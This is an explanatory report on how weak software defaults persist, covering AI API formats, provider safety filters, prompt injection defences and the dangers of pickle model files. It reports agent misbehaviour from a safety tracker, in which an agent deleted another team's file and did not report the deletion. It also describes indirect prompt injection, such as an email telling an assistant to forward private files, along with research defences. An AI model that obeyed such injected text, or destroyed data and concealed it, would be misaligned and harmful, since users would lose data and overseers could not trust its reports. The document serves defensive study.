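A default can last without any network effect because many people leave it alone. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants, covering decisions such as organ donation and retirement saving. Making an option the default increased its use by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. The effect varied widely between studies, and in a few the default made no difference or made people less likely to choose the option.

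Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons why people tend to stick with defaults. People may take a default as a recommendation, they may start to think of it as something they already have, or they may find it easier to do nothing. The first reason is especially relevant to security, because a programmer could reasonably assume that the designers of an encryption library knew more about encryption than its users.

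Manuel Egele and colleagues showed what can happen in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013). An Android programmer who wanted to use AES, a standard cipher, could ask for it in either of these ways:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES");
Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
```

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a "mode" determines how to handle a series of blocks. The first line does not specify a mode, so Android's library supplied electronic codebook mode (ECB), which encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks therefore produce identical output, so an encrypted picture can keep a recognisable outline. The second line specifies GCM, a mode that hides these repetitions and also detects tampering.

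Egele and colleagues examined 11,748 apps that used encryption and found at least one of six common mistakes in 88 percent of them. About 48 percent used ECB because the programmer had not specified a mode, while in 17 percent the programmer had chosen ECB explicitly. Many programmers in the first group probably used ECB only because it was the default, though some might have chosen it anyway.

This weak default was mostly not a case of lock-in, since many of the programmers presumably did not know they had made a choice. Anyone writing a new app could have used the second line without waiting for other developers. The default was harder for Google to fix, because changing the meaning of the first line could have left updated apps unable to read data they had already encrypted.

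AI coding tools could strengthen this kind of inertia. A language model learns to program from existing code, in which old libraries and settings appear far more often than recent ones. If programmers accept its suggestions, they add more examples of the same choices for later models to learn from. Each adopter would then make the popular choice more likely for the next, much as in Arthur's model, even if the programmers never compared the alternatives.

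Lukas Twist and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which tested eight models. The models often used NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, and in up to 45 percent of cases the task did not require it. When asked to start high-performance projects, for which Python was a poor choice, they still chose it 58 percent of the time. They never chose Rust, a faster language designed to prevent many memory errors.

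A popular choice is not necessarily insecure, however, and AI models have evidently learned to avoid some old mistakes while repeating others. The *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, from the security company Veracode, tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks that each had secure and insecure solutions. About 45 percent of the results contained a security flaw. The models avoided weak encryption in about 86 percent of the relevant tests, but prevented cross-site scripting in only about 14 percent.

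Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best available, and those models wrote code directly rather than working as agents that could read documentation and test their own work. The studies show that AI tools can repeat familiar choices, but not how often the tools of late 2026 do so. This repetition is easier to correct than human habit in one respect, because a developer can change a model's training or instructions once for everyone who uses it. AI tools can also rewrite old programs, which makes it easier to abandon the choices in them.

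### Why vendors neglect security at first

Somebody has to supply a weak default before programmers can leave it alone. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from technical difficulty. He was especially interested in companies competing to establish a platform.

Such a company needs to grow quickly because network effects may give most of the market to whichever company gets ahead. In the file format example, B needed a lead of only three users, so a company that delayed its format to make it safer could lose the whole market if three people chose its rival in the meantime. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Anderson and Moore called the "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3"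 attitude perfectly rational.

The company also needs other people to write software for its platform, and security makes that harder. A program is easier to write if it can read any file and contact any server without asking permission each time. *Security Economics*, Anderson's 2012 history of the field, applies this to Windows. In his view, Microsoft had to please developers at least as much as users to beat the Mac and IBM's OS/2, and its engineers were not careless.

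Buyers do little to correct this, because they cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. Buyers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra for the better product, so its maker has no reason to spend more. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Anderson and Moore added that the security a new platform does have often leaves the work to users, for example by asking them to make decisions about warnings they don't understand.

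Once a company has won its market, it is freer to add security. Microsoft roughly fits this prediction, since its big security update for Windows XP came after Internet Explorer had won the market. But viruses and other attacks had also become a much bigger problem by then, so the timing does not prove that Microsoft had been waiting for its rivals to lose. A company might also neglect security because it is small and has few experts.

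Anderson's argument explains how weak defaults begin better than it explains why they last. Once a company is dominant, it no longer needs the loose design that helped it win. It has the money to correct its early choices, and some of its customers may want it to. By then, though, stricter rules would break other people's programs, including some that drew customers to the platform, so the loose design can be hard to abandon.

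### Harm to other people

A weak safety default can be harder to remove than an inconvenient feature because the people who could change it may not suffer from it. Suppose making a program safer would cost a developer $1,000. The change would save the developer $300 in expected losses and other people $5,000. It would be worthwhile overall, but the developer would lose $700 by making it.

More generally, let `c` be the cost of a change, `g` the developer's own gain and `h` the gain to everyone else. The developer has a financial reason to act only if `g` is greater than `c`. A harmful default can therefore last whenever:

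`g < c < g + h`

An inconvenient feature is less likely to fall into this gap. If a shop's website has a slow search box, customers notice and may go elsewhere, so the shop shares their loss and `g` rises. If the site stores passwords badly, customers may notice nothing for years. Even when criminals use the passwords, often on a different site, the victims may never learn where the criminals got them. The shop therefore has much less reason to fix the storage than the search box, even if the storage does more harm.

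Sometimes the victims are not customers. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* describes research from 2000 that compared insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect them to the internet do not pay for all the damage they cause. The economist Hal Varian made a similar point about antivirus software that year. Viruses at the time typically used infected computers to overload the website of a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Someone might pay $20 to protect their own files from a virus, but would be less willing to pay it to protect a rich company.

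This also limits how far the laboratory results apply to safety. Hossain and Morgan's participants abandoned the worse platform because they got 7 points there and could get 9 on the better one. Suppose both platforms had paid participants 9 points, but the worse one had also taken 2 points from each of four people outside the room. No participant would have had a financial reason to leave, and anyone who left alone would still have lost most of their points. The group could have stayed with its first platform indefinitely, even if everyone knew the other was better.

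## Which AI interfaces are de facto standards, and what safety settings do they carry?

Most AI safety settings, such as OpenAI's storage setting, are specific to a particular model or the company that runs it, so rivals can copy a request format without copying the settings. The most likely exception is that chat formats mix a developer's instructions with text from strangers, which can let an attacker send instructions to someone else's AI model.

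### The formats in use

OpenAI's Chat Completions has the strongest claim to be a de facto standard. Early in 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote that it was "still the de facto standard despite the alternatives". OpenAI controls the format for its own customers, but each company that copied it decides whether to adopt OpenAI's changes, such as a new field.

OpenAI designed its newer format, Responses, for agents that use tools over many steps. In Chat Completions, the model outputs a tool call, and the developer's program runs the tool and sends the result back in another request. A Responses server can also run some tools itself, for example by searching a set of documents several times before it replies. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, already describes Responses as a de facto standard, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the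 description has no official weight.

Open Responses, the published specification based on Responses, has a free licence that lets any company copy and change it, according to ecosyste.ms' *openresponses* (2026). Early adopters included Hugging Face, the web company Vercel and several makers of software for running models on one's own computer. InfoQ (2026) quoted the commenter Rituraj Pramanik, who found it "slightly ironic, but practical" to build an open standard on OpenAI's API and thought fragmentation was the real nightmare.

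Under Open Responses' *Specification*, a steering committee considers which widely used features to add. Providers can also add their own features, but they must prefix any new item type with their name, as in `acme:search_result`. Microsoft made a similar promise in 1997 to label its unapproved extensions to ECMAScript, but Open Responses makes the labels a condition of compliance.

Anthropic's Messages format is a smaller de facto standard. Google has a format of its own and also accepts OpenAI's.

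| Format | Who controls it | Who else accepts it | Where the developer's instructions go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others | A message labeled `system` or `developer` |
| Responses | OpenAI | Companies that support Open Responses | A field called `instructions` |
| Open Responses | A steering committee | Hugging Face, Vercel and others | As in Responses |
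| Messages | Anthropic | DeepSeek | A field called `system` |

The formats are most alike in how they describe tools. In each, the developer names the tool, explains its purpose in plain language and lists its inputs in JSON Schema, a notation that describes data and isn't owned by any AI company. OpenAI calls the list of inputs `parameters` and Anthropic calls it `input_schema`, but the contents can be identical. MCP uses JSON Schema too. However, this shared notation covers only a small part of the interfaces. In *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) still complained of a "dearth of industry-wide standards" for AI software, including its interfaces.

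### A request, field by field

Suppose that an online shop uses an AI model to answer questions about orders. In the Responses format, its program might send this:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "instructions": "Help customers with their orders.",
  "input": "Where is order 1182?",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "find_order",
      "description": "Finds an order by its number.",
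      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["number"]
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "refund_order",
      "description": "Refunds an order in full.",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["number"]
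      }
    }
  ],
  "tool_choice": {
    "type": "allowed_tools",
    "mode": "auto",
    "tools": [{ "type": "function", "name": "find_order" }]
  },
  "truncation": "disabled",
  "store": false
}
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| `model` | Chooses the model |
| `instructions` | Gives the model the shop's directions |
| `input` | Contains the customer's question |
| `tools` | Describes two actions that the shop's program can carry out |
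| `tool_choice` | Lets the model find an order but not refund one |
| `truncation` | Tells the server not to shorten a conversation that is too long |
| `store` | Tells the provider not to keep the reply for later requests |

The model cannot search the shop's records itself. It replies with the name `find_order` and the number 1182, and the shop's program runs the search and returns the result.

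Three of these fields affect safety. `store` is a privacy setting. `tool_choice` limits which tools the model can call, and Open Responses requires the server to reject or suppress any call to a tool that is not on the allowed list. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds even if someone persuades the model to attempt a refund. The specification presents the allowed list mainly as a way to save money, because removing a tool from the request would change text that the provider has cached. It also suggests using the list to give different users different permissions.

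`truncation` is less obviously a safety setting. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the request fails if the developer has chosen `disabled`, but with `auto` the server may drop earlier parts of the conversation. Open Responses recommends that servers keep the developer's instructions when they do this, but does not require it. A compliant server could therefore discard a rule such as "never give medical advice" halfway through a long conversation.

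Open Responses defines no setting for a content filter, such as a field for how strictly to filter requests for help with a weapon, and neither did Chat Completions when other companies copied it. Open Responses also lets each provider choose whether to send a model's reasoning in full, encrypt it, summarise it or leave it out, so a developer who wants to check the reasoning for signs of trouble may be able to with one provider but not another.

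### Where a safety setting can sit

A company that offers an AI product can restrict what the product does at four layers:

| Layer | Example | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent | The company that trained it, or anyone who can download and retrain it | Usually weeks or months |
| The provider's filters and monitoring | Software blocks a violent reply | The company that runs the model | Within hours, if it chooses |
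| The request's parameters | The developer sets `store: false` | The developer, within the provider's limits | With the next request |
| The developer's own code | The shop asks an employee to approve large refunds | The developer | With the next software update |

Unlike training, which affects what the model writes, a filter affects what reaches the user. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the company's filters do not directly influence the model's behavior. When a filter blocks a reply, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback.

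Providers can change filters quickly, but they do not always do so. Google Cloud ties its adjustable filters to model versions and does not update them after a model's release. Developers can therefore rely on a model's filters to stay the same, but must wait for a new model to get better ones.

Monitoring across many requests can detect misuse that a single request may not reveal, such as when one account asks fifty related questions about a chemical. OpenAI's API has a field called `safety_identifier`, where a developer can enter a scrambled code for each customer. If a customer breaks OpenAI's rules, OpenAI can then act against that person without cutting off the developer's whole product. The field is optional, and this kind of response is harder when a developer leaves it out.

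The developer's own code is the only layer that stays the same when the developer switches providers. It is also the layer developers are most likely to neglect, since it often protects other people more than the developers themselves.

### What providers do by default

Google has loosened its default filter settings without making developers change their requests. Developers can set a threshold for each type of harmful content. If they set nothing, these defaults apply:

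| Year of the documentation | Default threshold for most types of content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Block some | Google |
| 2025 | Block none for newer stable models, block some for others | Google |
| 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Google |

"Block some" stops content with a medium or high probability of being harmful. "Block none" lets everything through but returns scores so developers can apply their own rules, while "Off" lets everything through without scores. Google's *Safety settings* cites "the model's inherent safety" as the reason for the current default. Google also keeps some protections that developers cannot turn off. According to *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app development service Firebase, these cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

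It is hard to say whether "Off" is a weak default. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, an extra filter might mostly block innocent ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The filters are also fairly crude, since the basic version scores text by how likely it is to be harmful, not by how serious the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. But Google's documentation includes no measurements of how much harmful content gets through with the filters off, so developers have to trust the company or run their own tests.

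Developers might not know that the filters are off. In June 2026, Google Cloud's page listed the default as "Off" in one place and as the old setting, which blocks content with a medium or high probability of harm, in another. A developer who read only the second would think the filters were on.

Microsoft made the opposite choice for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, and applies default safety policies to all of them except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and sort text in each category into four levels of severity. By default they block the top two, medium and high, according to Open Exam Prep's study guide *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*. If a customer's message is over the limit, the model never receives it.

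According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, developers can adjust Azure's filters, but most need special approval to turn them off completely. A developer who buys access to the same model directly from OpenAI does not get Microsoft's filters. OpenAI has its own safeguards and offers a free tool that scores text for harmful content, but the developer has to call this tool separately and decide what to do with the scores.

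The French company Mistral broadly followed the format of Chat Completions but added a field called `safe_prompt`, which was off by default. If a developer turned it on, Mistral put a short passage before the conversation, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth". This was easy to implement and understand, but it relied on the model to follow the instructions. A program written for OpenAI would not have sent the field, so it would have got the weaker setting by default.

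These companies accept broadly similar requests, but their defaults range from a filter that most customers cannot remove to no adjustable filtering. The request format evidently did not require any of them to copy another's defaults.

### One format, different behaviour

The models themselves differ even more. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the probability that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will defeat a model's safeguards. Another test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks:

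| Model | Chemical safeguards defeated | Biological safeguards defeated | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

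Google's models varied greatly. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, while Faisal reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can reach all of Google's models through the same API, so the request format cannot explain the differences. A developer could switch from the safest of the three to the least safe by changing only the `model` field.

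Products built on the same trained model can behave differently. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the release of one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic could therefore keep the stricter version as the default for most people without training a second model or inventing a second format.

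A compatible request format only means that a program will still run when a developer switches models. A developer who has tested a product with one model may still assume that a replacement is equally safe because it accepts the same requests.

### Settings lost in translation

Google's version of Chat Completions shows how a copied format can leave out a safety setting. The original format has no field for Google's filters, so Google's documentation told developers to put `safety_settings` in `extra_body`, which holds anything outside the standard format. But Ezio_Auditore reported in *How to set safety_settings via OpenAI API?* that Google rejected every version they tried as invalid.

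In another thread, *Safety_settings not working when using OpenAI compatibility extra body*, someone replied that Google had not yet implemented the feature and apologised for the mistake in the documentation. Developers kept asking for it, and in *Safety_settings still doen't work in OpenAI API Compatibility Layer?*, one complained that a Google developer had promised a fix in May and again in July.

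The missing setting could make a product too strict or too loose. A medical publisher using OpenAI's format could not relax the filter on a model that blocked some content by default, and the maker of a children's app could not turn on the filters for a newer model that had them off. Either developer could have switched to Google's own format, but would have had to rewrite part of the program.

Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores most unsupported OpenAI fields instead of returning an error. Its documentation has listed `store` among the ignored fields, along with `user`, an older field that developers used to identify individual customers. A developer who moved a program to Anthropic could therefore send `store: false` and wrongly assume that it controlled how long Anthropic kept the data. Anthropic has its own data rules, which may be just as strict, but the field does not affect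 them.

Open Responses does not fully solve this problem. It recommends that providers make any fields they add optional, so that programs can safely ignore them. This is sensible for a field that reports how long a reply took, but an error would be safer for a filter setting, because the developer needs to know that the protection is missing.

None of this meets the three-part test for lock-in. Google could add the missing setting without asking OpenAI, and existing programs would keep working. The danger comes from inertia, because a developer who uses only the fields that every provider accepts will leave provider-specific safety settings at their defaults, often without knowing they exist.

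### Instructions and data in one stream

Chat formats have a deeper weakness that no provider has been able to fix with a new setting. An AI assistant receives its developer's and user's instructions as text, the same form in which it receives documents, emails and web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction it should follow.

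Microsoft distinguishes direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect ones, which an attacker hides in outside content such as a document or email. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) adds tool results and support tickets to the places where an attack can be hidden. Indirect attacks are usually the greater concern for agents, because the user may have done nothing wrong. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one message contains an instruction to forward private files to an outside address. If the assistant has a tool for sending email, it might forward them.

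*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

The cause is that language models have no separate input for commands. A request has separate, labeled parts, but the server normally joins them into one sequence, with special markers where each part begins and ends. As Scotti and colleagues explain, the model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it.

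Long conversations make the problem worse. When a developer continues an earlier exchange in Open Responses, the server loads the old input and reply, then adds the new input. A malicious document from the first request can therefore still influence the model several requests later.

Databases once had a similar weakness. A website might build a command by inserting a visitor's name into it, and a visitor could type part of a command instead of a name. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. AI developers have found this separation much harder to achieve, because people want a model to understand the text it reads and sometimes to act on it. If someone emails that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, a good assistant should change the calendar.

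### Why labels only partly help

Role labels give the model some indication of whose instructions to trust. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or tool result. This made the model much more resistant to attacks, including types that were not in its training data.

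But a label is only more input to the model. The model learns from examples to usually ignore commands in tool results, and an attacker can look for wording unlike those examples. By contrast, an operating system that denies access to a file applies the same rule however the request is worded.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks in its tests but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. The second figure means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who could make `n` attempts would succeed at least once with this probability:

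`1 − 0.9713ⁿ`

If each attack has a 3 percent chance of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent after 24 attempts and 95 percent after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who fails can learn from the result and OpenAI can block accounts or update its filters. The test attacks may also have been harder or easier to stop than those that criminals use. Still, blocking 97 percent of attacks is much less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' emails than 97 percent accuracy would be for a spelling checker.

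Providers can also add a filter that checks text for attacks before it reaches the model. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, in 2024 Azure's filter for direct attacks was on by default, but its filter for indirect attacks was off. To use the second filter, developers had to put tags around each document inside the message. Microsoft relied on tags because Chat Completions had no separate place for untrusted text.

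### Attempts to separate them

To teach models a firmer boundary between instructions and data, Sizhe Chen and colleagues, in *StruQ* (2024), trained two small models to take instructions from only one part of their input. The training included documents with instructions that the models had to ignore. Software also removed the boundary markers from the data so that an attacker could not fake the end of a document.

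Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, but attacks optimised by computer against one of the models still succeeded more than half the time. In a second paper, *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues showed the models both a good and a bad response to each attack during training, which brought the success rate below 10 percent even for much more sophisticated attacks.

Those figures did not hold against stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original researchers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

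Egor Zverev and colleagues changed the model itself in *ASIDE* (2025). A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE gives the same token a different list depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, so every token is marked as one or the other. This made models better at telling the two apart without special safety training, but a model still has to learn how to use the distinction.

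Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, assumes that the model will sometimes fall for an attack and limits what can happen next. If a user asks the system to send Bob the document he wanted at the last meeting, it works like this:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, get Bob's address and the document's name from them, and send the document.
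2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address and the name. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks the developer's rules before it sends anything.

A hidden instruction in the notes cannot add a step, because the first model never reads the notes. It could still make the second model pick out the wrong address, so the system also needs rules about who may receive a document.

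CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests with this protection, compared with 84 percent for a system without it. That is a moderate loss for a guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgement. However, someone must write the rules, and a malicious email can still mislead a person who reads the assistant's summary of it. The design also works better for tasks that a model can plan in advance than for tasks where each step depends on the contents of the last document.

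### Is the format or the model the obstacle?

If OpenAI added a field called `untrusted` to its request format and every other provider copied it, current models would receive it as one more marker in the same stream of text. They might resist more attacks, especially after some training, but they could still make mistakes, because the format alone cannot make a model treat trusted and untrusted text differently.

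If a company built a model that never followed instructions in its data, existing formats could already supply much of what the model would need. The Responses format has separate places for the developer's instructions and tool results. Open Responses describes the model's input as a sequence, but it lets the server translate the request into any internal form the provider chooses, so a provider could send instructions and tool results to two separate model inputs and still comply.

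The model is therefore the main obstacle at present. The mixed stream does not yet meet the three-part test for lock-in to a format, because nobody has a general-purpose model that reliably separates instructions from data. CaMeL is the strongest alternative, and developers can build something like it without a new request format. Those who don't are more likely to be avoiding the extra work, or to need an agent that can change its plans freely, than to be held back by the format.

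The format could become a bigger obstacle once a better model exists. Many programs paste a document into the user's message below a request such as "Summarise this", so the server cannot detect where the user's words end and the document begins. Treating the whole message as data would break the program, and treating it all as instructions would leave the old weakness in place. The provider would probably have to make the separation optional for existing programs, as Ecma's committee did with strict mode, and wait for developers to rewrite them.

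## What happened when the standard model file could run hidden code?

The standard model file had a weakness built in, whereas companies could copy OpenAI's request format without its safety settings. For years, developers usually saved AI models with pickle, a Python format that lets a file run code on the computer that opens it. Programs had to run some of this code to open many existing models, so they took on the weakness along with the format. A safer format has existed since September 2022, and most popular new models now use it or another alternative, but many old pickle files remain.

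### A file that is also a program

Pickle saves an object by writing a list of instructions for building it again. A small interpreter inside Python later carries out these instructions in order, keeping the values it needs on a stack. Suppose a program saves the fraction 3/4. In simplified form, the file contains:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| `GLOBAL fractions Fraction` | Finds Python's function for making fractions |
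| `3`, `4` | Puts the two numbers on the stack |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those numbers |
| `STOP` | Returns the finished fraction |

The file contains the name of the function to call, and Python's ordinary loader accepts almost any name. An attacker can therefore replace the function for making fractions with one that runs commands. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the file, with that person's permissions. The attacker can also put them before the instructions for an ordinary model, which then loads and works as usual, so the victim may not notice.

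Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PICKLEBALL* that security researchers had publicised the danger since 2011. Others have since found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The threat can also come from insiders. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited a ByteDance intern who disrupted the company's training runs by hiding code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

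PyTorch, the main software library for building AI models, adopted pickle anyway because it came with Python, the language most AI researchers already used, and could save almost any object without extra work. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that a PyTorch file can hold a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its design and the current state of its training. A researcher could stop training and resume later from the same file.

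Hugging Face later described the danger as "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding". This roughly fits Anderson's argument that platforms neglect security while they are growing, although PyTorch's developers may have just used Python's built-in tool. The risk grew when people began to download models from strangers. By April 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

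### A format that stores only numbers

Hugging Face released the safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header comes next and describes each block of numbers in JSON, and the numbers themselves fill the rest of the file. A very small model might have this header:

```json
{
  "layer1.weight": {
    "dtype": "F32",
    "shape": [2, 3],
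    "data_offsets": [0, 24]
  }
}
```

This describes a table with two rows and three columns. Its six numbers take four bytes each, so they fill the first 24 bytes of the data. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run. A program can also read one block of numbers without loading the rest, which makes large models faster to open.

A simple format can still have a badly written loader, so Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits examine the safetensors software. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that, after the results, the three organisations decided to move towards making safetensors their default.

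Safetensors cannot store a model's design, which usually comes from a library already on the user's computer. Some publishers instead put their own Python files next to the weights. Users of Hugging Face's Transformers library must turn on a setting called `trust_remote_code` to run this code.

That kind of safeguard can also fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, another of the company's libraries, that let a malicious repository (the online folder that holds a model's files) run code on any machine that loaded it. Safetensors removes the danger from the weights file, but the other files that come with it can still be dangerous.

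### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but added an option, `weights_only`, to limit what it could do. It arrived in version 1.13 in 2022. With the option on, the loader still follows a pickle file's instructions but can call only functions on a short approved list. It accepts basic items such as numbers, text and lists, along with tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers. The developers left the option off by default, as described in *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, the note that accompanied the change.

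PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that this would change. It turned the option on by default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025 as "an important security improvement measure". Kellas and colleagues date the release to November 2024, but that was when PyTorch's developers announced the change for test versions. The new default altered the meaning of the first of these lines:

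```python
torch.load("model.pt")
torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=False)
```

Before version 2.6, both lines ran whatever code the file contained. The first now uses the restricted loader, while the second still runs everything.

If a file needs a function that is not on the approved list, loading stops with an error. Users can then turn the protection off with `weights_only=False`, which according to the error message "will likely succeed", or approve the missing function by name. The message warns them to do either only if they trust the file. Turning the protection off is easier, particularly for someone who has never heard of the function. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object rather than just its weights.

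The restricted loader has had serious flaws too. In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, disclosed that a malicious file could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, but users of older versions were exposed even if they had chosen to turn the protection on.

In January 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) described another flaw, which let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the Linux distribution's PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages as vulnerable.

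Some people could not easily upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who had to stay on version 2.1.2 described getting a series of errors while trying to add ten later changes by hand. Someone replied on PyTorch's forum that such an old version was not worth repairing, and that the flaw only mattered to people who loaded untrusted models, which they generally shouldn't do. That advice is sound but hard to follow on a site where most models come from strangers.

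### Why some libraries turned the protection off

Kellas and colleagues tested how many existing models the restricted loader could handle. They could download and analyse the files from 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered a model only as pickle files, and compared the functions in each file with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories, or 15.4 percent, at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

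Most of the missing functions were benign. Many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, whose objects had been saved in the model file. The restricted loader rejects every function outside its list because it cannot determine whether one is harmless in a particular file.

Flair, a library for analysing text, has a model that finds the names of people and places in English sentences and has been downloaded more than a million times. The model needs functions that PyTorch has not approved, so Flair's maintainers changed the library to turn off the restricted loader whenever it opened a model. People who use Flair in the normal way get the old, unsafe behaviour even with a new version of PyTorch, and may never see a warning from PyTorch.

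Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users. The maintainers had a reasonable motive, since an update that breaks a popular model brings immediate complaints, while an attack may never come. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) also attributes low use of the restricted loader to compatibility concerns.

Flair's users can still check a file before loading it, because Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious functions and displays the results. But the scanner flagged the Flair model too, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

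False alarms like this are common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 706 harmless files with the scanner that Hugging Face uses, and it flagged 177 of them. If a quarter of harmless files trigger a warning, people will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Researchers have tried to make both loaders and scanners more precise. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones. Because a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load, maintainers under pressure from users might turn off this protection as well. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that checks how a file uses a function, not just the function's name. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged only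 0.7 percent of the harmless ones.

### How many pickle files are left?

Kellas and colleagues also measured which model formats were used on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025. They looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whose number grew from 2,296 in the first measurement to 16,661 in the last. At the end, 44.9 percent still contained pickle files. The researchers report that 21 percent offered no other format, but elsewhere they mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be about 27 percent of the final sample.

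Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the same period, but about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Hugging Face counts downloads for a whole repository, so its figures can't be used to tell which file people opened. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month, which is a better measure of how many people had no safer choice.

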